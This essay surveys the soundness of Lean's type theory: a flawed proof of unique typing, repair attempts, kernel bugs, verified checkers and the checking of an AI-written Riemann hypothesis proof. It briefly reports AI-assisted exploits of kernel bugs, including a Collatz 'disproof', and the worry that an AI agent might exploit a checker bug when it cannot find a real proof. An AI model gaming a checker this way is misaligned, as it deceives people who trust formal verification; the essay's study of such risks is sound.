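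The inversion properties need proof because a long chain of definitional equalities might in principle lead from ℕ to ℕ → ℕ. In extensional type theory, where every provable equality is also definitional, ℕ ≡ ℕ → ℕ holds whenever the assumptions are contradictory. As in the halting argument, the set model doesn't help when the assumptions are contradictory. Even without contradictory assumptions, it can map different types to the same set. For example, if Empty has no members and Bool has two, the model maps both Empty → ℕ and Empty → Bool to the set whose only member is the empty function, even though ℕ and Bool are different.

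The proof of subject reduction uses both unique typing and inversion. Suppose (λx : α. e) a has a type. We want to show that e[a/x] has the same type. The function must have some type ∀x : α′. β′ with a : α′. It also has type ∀x : α. β, from its annotation. By unique typing, these two function types are definitionally equal, and by inversion, so are their corresponding parts. Hence a : α, and e[a/x] has type β[a/x], which is definitionally equal to β′[a/x], the type of the application. Without inversion, a might belong to α′ but not to α, and the reduced term might have no type.

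To prove inversion, Carneiro used a version of the Church–Rosser theorem. In the λ-calculus, this theorem guarantees that if a term reduces to e₁ in one way and to e₂ in another, both can reduce further to a common term. It fails for Lean, mainly because two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal even if neither reduces to the other. The thesis's version changes two things:

- Reduction may unfold recursion on a proof even when the proof is only a variable, as in the endless unfolding of Acc.
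- The two final terms need only agree up to differences between proofs and the rule λx. f x ≡ f.

Reduction can change the parts of a function type, but it can't turn a function type into a universe or one universe into another. So the inversion properties follow if definitionally equal types always reduce to forms that agree in this sense.

### The error

These proofs are circular because the Church–Rosser theorem concerns well-typed terms, and showing that a term stays well typed as it reduces requires definitional inversion, which was supposed to follow from Church–Rosser. To avoid this, Carneiro split typing and definitional equality into levels. At level 0, only identical terms are equal. A typing of level n may use the conversion rule with equalities up to level n, and an equality of level n + 1 may use typings of level n. He could then assume inversion for level n and prove it for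 level n + 1.

Carneiro announced the proof of unique typing in March 2018. When asked whether it was a Lean proof, he said it wasn't, but that it was "sufficiently subtle that it might be a good idea to formalize it". By July 2024 he was formalizing it as part of Lean4Lean, his project to verify a Lean checker in Lean, and his slides from that month list both theorems as conjectures.

Carneiro describes the error in his 2026 paper on Lean4Lean. It concerns replacing a variable x in a term e by another term e′ of the same type. If the typing of e has level i and the typing of e′ has level j, then

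```
the proof needs    e[e′/x] to have its type at level max(i, j)
what holds is      e[e′/x] has its type at level i + j
```

The levels add up because substitution replaces the variable in the derivation for e with the derivation for e′. If the variable is i levels deep and the derivation for e′ has j levels, the combined depth there is i + j. With i = j = n, the new typing may have level 2n, but the induction has only established inversion up to level n. The proof can't avoid this problem because computing a function application always involves such a substitution.

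Carneiro still believes both properties are true. Nobody has found a term with two types that aren't definitionally equal, and the error in the proof doesn't suggest a way to construct one.

### Which results depended on the proof?

The consistency result still stands. Carneiro writes that there are other ways to build the model that avoid unique typing, and that the thesis already contains one. This is still a proof on paper, and in 2024 he noted that the model theory of Lean had not been formalized. Since the other proof failed, that is a reason for some caution. But the set-theoretic construction is much more standard, and in 2018 he called it the easiest part of the work. Bresolin and Mamino have since worked through the model in detail to prove a theorem about Lean and arithmetic.

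Subject reduction for the ideal judgement no longer has a complete proof, because the argument above uses both unique typing and inversion. The non-halting half of the undecidability proof is also incomplete. The search procedure for definitional equality that Carneiro mentioned in 2018 is no longer justified either, because he derived it from the reduction in the failed proof. The examples in which Lean's checker violates transitivity and subject reduction are unaffected, since anyone can run them.

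The correctness of the type checker also depends on the missing theorems. A checker compares terms without recording the type at which they are equal. Suppose e₁ ≡ e₂ as terms of type α and e₂ ≡ e₃ as terms of type β. The rules in Lean4Lean allow the conclusion e₁ ≡ e₃ only if the types match. Unique typing guarantees that they do, because e₂ has both types. Some of the kernel's optimizations also rely on unique typing.

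Breitner ran into the lack of inversion in practice, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). In the summer of 2026 he built an experimental checker that justified each of its steps in set theory. Before reducing (λx : α. e) a, the checker had to establish that the value of the argument a was in the function's domain. This doesn't follow from the whole application belonging to some set, so the checker had to infer types again and compare them. That work was one of two reasons the checker was too slow, and he abandoned it.

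### Attempts at a repair

Carneiro's 2026 paper mentions two approaches from earlier research. One adapts methods from MetaRocq, a similar verification project for Rocq. The other writes the types explicitly into every term, which makes unique typing almost immediate, but one must then show that Lean's ordinary terms can be annotated this way, which is the original problem in another form.

In *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation*, published in July 2026, Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues present a third approach and explain why the two usual methods don't suit Lean. Proofs in the style of Church–Rosser have trouble with the rule λx. f x ≡ f. For example, λx : A. (λy : B. y) x reduces to λy : B. y by that rule, but to λx : A. x by ordinary function application. If A and B aren't definitionally equal, the two results can't be reduced to a common term. The other method is to prove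 that every computation ends, which is false in Lean. Such a proof would also imply consistency, so a project like Lean4Lean couldn't carry it out inside Lean.

The new method describes a term by finite observations of it, such as that a type reduces to a function type. A computation that never ends may yield no observations. Carneiro and colleagues prove that if two definitionally equal types can both be observed to be function types, they reduce to function types whose corresponding parts are definitionally equal. This gives inversion for function types, and subject reduction follows. The proof uses little more than induction on the natural numbers.

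Their main example is a theory with U : U, which is inconsistent. Even there, definitionally equal function types have equal parts, so inversion doesn't depend on consistency. They also explain how to treat a hierarchy of universes, and extend the method to pairs, natural numbers, unrestricted recursion, an equality type and proof-irrelevant propositions. They checked proofs in Agda, Lean and Rocq with help from the AI model Claude. They write that the Agda and Lean versions together cover all these features, although their table of checked features has no column for propositions.

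This is not yet a proof for Lean. Carneiro and colleagues say they are still far from covering every detail of Lean or Rocq, such as inductive types and proof irrelevance with axiom K, the principle that every proof of x = x equals refl. Their equality type distinguishes between different proofs, and they show that the definitional form of K can't be derived for it. The paper treats proof irrelevance and recursion on equality separately, but Lean needs both for the same type.

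*Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, September 2026) translates Lean's terms into Dedukti, a framework for exchanging proofs between proof assistants. The paper's proof that this translation is correct still has to assume unique typing and that equal universes have equal levels. Citing a personal communication from Carneiro, Blanqui and Vaishnav report that the thesis's proof is incorrect, and they say that work to prove these properties for all of Lean is under way. They describe the July proof as only partly formal.

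On 3 December 2026, Breitner mentioned rumours that the theoretical part of Lean4Lean was finished, "but only by AI and thus not yet published".

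## How far does the thesis support trust in proofs that Lean checks today?

A consistent system can still prove false statements about numbers. Suppose ZFC is consistent, and we add to it the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the extended system is also consistent. Yet it proves that some number encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, and there is no such number. So Lean's consistency isn't by itself a reason to believe what Lean proves.

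### From consistency to truth

The thesis's model does give such a reason, at least for arithmetic. Bresolin and Mamino prove this for second-order arithmetic, a language that can quantify over natural numbers and over sets of natural numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which they write as

```
∀a. ∃b. ∀c. ∀d.   (c+2)·(d+2) ≠ a+b   and   (c+2)·(d+2) ≠ a+b+2
```

A number greater than 1 is prime if it isn't a product of two factors that are both at least 2. So the formula means that for every a, there are primes a+b and a+b+2 with a+b at least a. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem states that Lean proves a sentence of second-order arithmetic exactly when ZFC with inaccessible cardinals proves it. This implies that if Lean accepted a proof of the formula, a mathematician who believes in ZFC and inaccessible cardinals should conclude that the twin prime conjecture is true.

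To get from Lean to set theory, they work out how Carneiro's model interprets ℕ. The set ⟦ℕ⟧ is a copy of the set theorist's natural numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication. Working through a sentence φ piece by piece, they show that ⟦φ⟧ is {•} if φ is true of the ordinary natural numbers and ∅ if it is false. A Lean proof of φ corresponds to a member of ⟦φ⟧, so φ must be true. They prove this half of the theorem on paper, using the soundness theorem but not unique typing.

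The other half uses Werner's type SET and shows that the natural numbers inside SET match Lean's own. Bresolin checked that step in Lean. The choice of SET matters because Lean can also construct models of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", whose natural numbers don't match Lean's.

Bresolin and Mamino describe their set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. For the equivalence to hold, this must mean a list of axioms, "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for each n, rather than the stronger single axiom that there are infinitely many. The difference doesn't affect whether to believe a Lean theorem, because the step from Lean to set theory works under either reading.

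Second-order arithmetic can't quantify over all functions from real numbers to real numbers. In the discussion Rute (2025) started with *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, James Hanson argued that the agreement between Lean and set theory extends much further, to statements about any structure that set theory can define and prove essentially unique. He excluded theorems whose statements mention Lean's choice function, since the choices may differ between the two systems.

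### What changed in Lean 4

These results concern the logic in the thesis, which differs somewhat from Lean 4's. Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite, but its developers kept the C++ kernel and extended it, mainly for speed. According to Carneiro, most of the extensions are abbreviations, but nested inductive types and a rule called η for structures change the theory enough that the thesis's soundness proof no longer applies directly. Ullrich's *An Extensible Theorem Proving Frontend* (2023) gave the first formal description of Lean 4's type theory, as additions to the thesis's rules.

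One addition is built-in arithmetic. Lean 3 represented a large number as nested function applications. Lean 4 stores it as a single value and multiplies using an ordinary library for big numbers. Ullrich's rules make the stored value n + 1 definitionally equal to succ n, so no new theorems become provable. But an error in the library could lead the kernel to accept a false theorem, so users have to trust the library too.

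The η rule for structures makes a pair p definitionally equal to the pair of its components, (p.1, p.2). In Lean 3 this equality was provable but not definitional. Ullrich argues that the change is harmless because the thesis's soundness proof already uses this rule for a basic type of pairs.

Nested inductive types are harder. For example, each node of a tree may carry a list of smaller trees, so the type Tree occurs inside List in its own declaration. Lean 3 translated such declarations into simpler types before they reached the kernel, but some computations then got stuck on conversions between the ordinary list type and its translated copy. Lean 4's kernel does the translation itself, checks the result, and then adds the computation rules that users expect. Ullrich gives full rules for types that refer to each other and cites a published model for them. For nested types he works through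 only the tree example, because the general construction is laborious. He expected the kernel change to add only modestly to the code that users must trust.

### Bugs in the kernel

Even a complete proof about the logic can't rule out mistakes in the C++ program that implements it. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history, but that the Lean 4 extensions introduced some.

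The best-known bug came to light on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited the translation of nested inductive types. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its constructors used, the translation dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it. An ill-typed term in that position could lead to a proof of False. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

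De Moura stresses that this was an error in the program, not a flaw in the theory. That seems right, but the error was in the part of Lean 4 that the thesis doesn't cover and that Ullrich described only by example.

An independent checker should catch such errors. The main one, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the parameter, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which the disproof also exploited. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

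Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Such cases turned up within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more mistakes, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes were found by a deliberate search, they don't show that independent checkers have saved anyone from believing a false theorem. Paulson also complained that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. The Collatz bug supports him, because it involved a translation that Lean 3 had kept outside the kernel.

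All these exploits require a program that sends declarations straight to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary front end rejects the ill-typed terms. Some users therefore proposed restricting such programs. De Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations itself.

Lean can also mislead users even when its kernel is sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how a bug in a function that cuts strings let Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with check marks. Ilunga's team found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

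Many people worried that an AI agent might look for such a bug when it couldn't find a real proof. In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

### Lean4Lean

Carneiro calls the history of Lean's kernel "a cautionary tale". In his view, developers need a process that prevents soundness bugs, because good intentions don't. Tests help little, because these bugs tend to occur where the developer didn't anticipate an error. The remaining options are independent reimplementation and formal verification, and his checker Lean4Lean is meant to provide both.

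Lean4Lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official C++ kernel. On a laptop processor, it checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 58.79 minutes, compared with 44.54 for the C++ kernel. But its independence is limited. The project's documentation, *Lean-for-Lean*, warns that the program derives directly from the C++ code and "likely shares some implementation bugs with it", and it did share the Collatz bug. Because the two programs are similar, a proof that Lean4Lean is correct is also evidence that the C++ kernel is.

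Carneiro's paper reports proofs about the checker's four central functions, which compute types, simplify terms and compare them. For example, if the comparison function returns "true" for two well-typed terms, they are definitionally equal by the ideal rules. The proofs assume unique typing and definitional inversion. They don't cover inductive types or the function that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted. Carneiro considers the omission of that function the most significant gap, because nobody can use the kernel without it.

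The verification attempt exposed a soundness bug before it was complete. Lean stores with each term a 20-bit number that records which variables the term leaves open. If the number is 0, the kernel assumes the term has none and skips some work. Carneiro couldn't prove that this shortcut was correct, because the number might not fit into 20 bits. When that happened, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value 0.

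He turned this into an exploit with universe levels. Since max(0, u) always equals u, applying max(0, …) 2²⁴ times to u still gives a level equal to u. But u is then nested so deeply that the stored number overflows, and Lean treats the result as independent of u. This makes it possible to derive U₀ ≡ U₁. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but Carneiro says his proof still relies on an assumption about the stored number that isn't strictly true.

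When announcing a talk in January 2026, Carneiro described Lean's metatheory as "not yet completely understood" and repeated that nobody had formalized the soundness proof. These remarks are about Lean in general. His paper doesn't directly discuss proofs written by AI. Its most relevant comment is about the speed of comparing terms, where he says he only aims to check existing Lean projects, "not adversarial inputs".

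### Con-leche

Lean4Lean's verification needs unique typing and inversion, but Breitner found a way to verify his checker, con-leche, without them. Con-leche is also written in Lean, and Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that the proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, following Carneiro's. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of False. The theorem relates what the program accepts directly to sets. Since one set can belong to many others, the theorem doesn't require two types of the same term to be definitionally equal.

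Con-leche's proof also fills much of the gap that Carneiro pointed out in January. The official kernel has checked the proof, and it applies to Lean 4 as people use it, since con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. While working toward con-leche, Breitner built a tool that constructs any inductive type, including nested ones, from five basic types and proves that the expected computation rules hold as equalities. But the theorem about con-leche covers only that program. It doesn't establish what the thesis's soundness theorem establishes for Lean 3, that everything derivable from the rules holds in the model.

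Users of con-leche still have to assume that the set theory is consistent. They also rely on the official kernel's check of the correctness proof. This is somewhat circular, but a kernel bug would matter here only if that proof exploited it. Finally, Lean's compiler could turn correct source code into a faulty program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved with a verification tool that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to contain the same bug.

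The verified checker con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October 2026, Lean has included con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and Lean4Lean, and a single command checks a project with all four. De Moura expected the verification of Lean4Lean to be finished within months.

Lean's developers are also changing the logic. This Kernel Logic Renovation is meant to make checkers easier to write, which should also bring more of them into the Lean Kernel Arena. Arthur Adjedj is implementing the plan. Breitner reviews each change, makes the same change in con-leche and repairs the correctness proof. If a change made the logic inconsistent, the proof should be impossible to repair. Carneiro had intended Lean4Lean to provide this kind of safeguard.

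### A proof of 17 million lines

These checkers soon had a hard test when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). No referee could read all of Alpöge's proof, so confidence in it has to come from the checks.

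Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published results throughout the first day. On the second day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The checks address different worries:

| Worry | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The proof uses an extra axiom | List every axiom behind the theorem | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
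| The theorem differs from the intended one | Compare it with a statement that uses only Mathlib | Two separate tools found a match |
| Code in the library interferes with the checking | Export the proof as plain data and check that | The checkers ran on the export |
| The official kernel has a bug | Run nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Lean's logic is flawed, or a checker misapplies it | Run con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
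| Lean's compiler has a bug | Run con-ron | Accepted by the second day |

Lean4Lean also accepted all 175,187 files of the library, five of them only after Sutherland raised its limit on computation steps. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean initially declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, but a newer version of con-leche supported that type.

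If Lean's rules allowed a proof of False, every checker that correctly implements those rules would accept it. This is why the certification cites the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, and the thesis's set-theoretic model supports the result on this point.

The certification states that these two checkers "cannot accept a false proof". De Moura describes the theorem as a consistency result, and consistency alone wouldn't make the Riemann hypothesis true. Bresolin and Mamino supply the missing step, which is that Lean's natural numbers are the ordinary ones in Carneiro's model. This step applies to the Riemann hypothesis because the hypothesis is equivalent to known statements of arithmetic.

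### What the theorem means

No checker can determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. With some notation simplified, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is

```
∀ s : ℂ.  riemannZeta s = 0  →  s is not −2, −4, −6, …  →  s ≠ 1  →  s.re = 1/2
```

The statement means that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas a Lean function must return something for every input. A reader who wants to be sure of the statement also has to check how Mathlib defines riemannZeta. If that definition were wrong, every checker would still accept a proof, but it would prove a different statement.

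In this case, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement, and it was already part of Mathlib. An AI-written proof about newly defined objects may come with its own definitions, and then someone has to read those too. The certification applied the four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which also discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code, but nobody had yet systematically tested whether that code proves what the papers claim.
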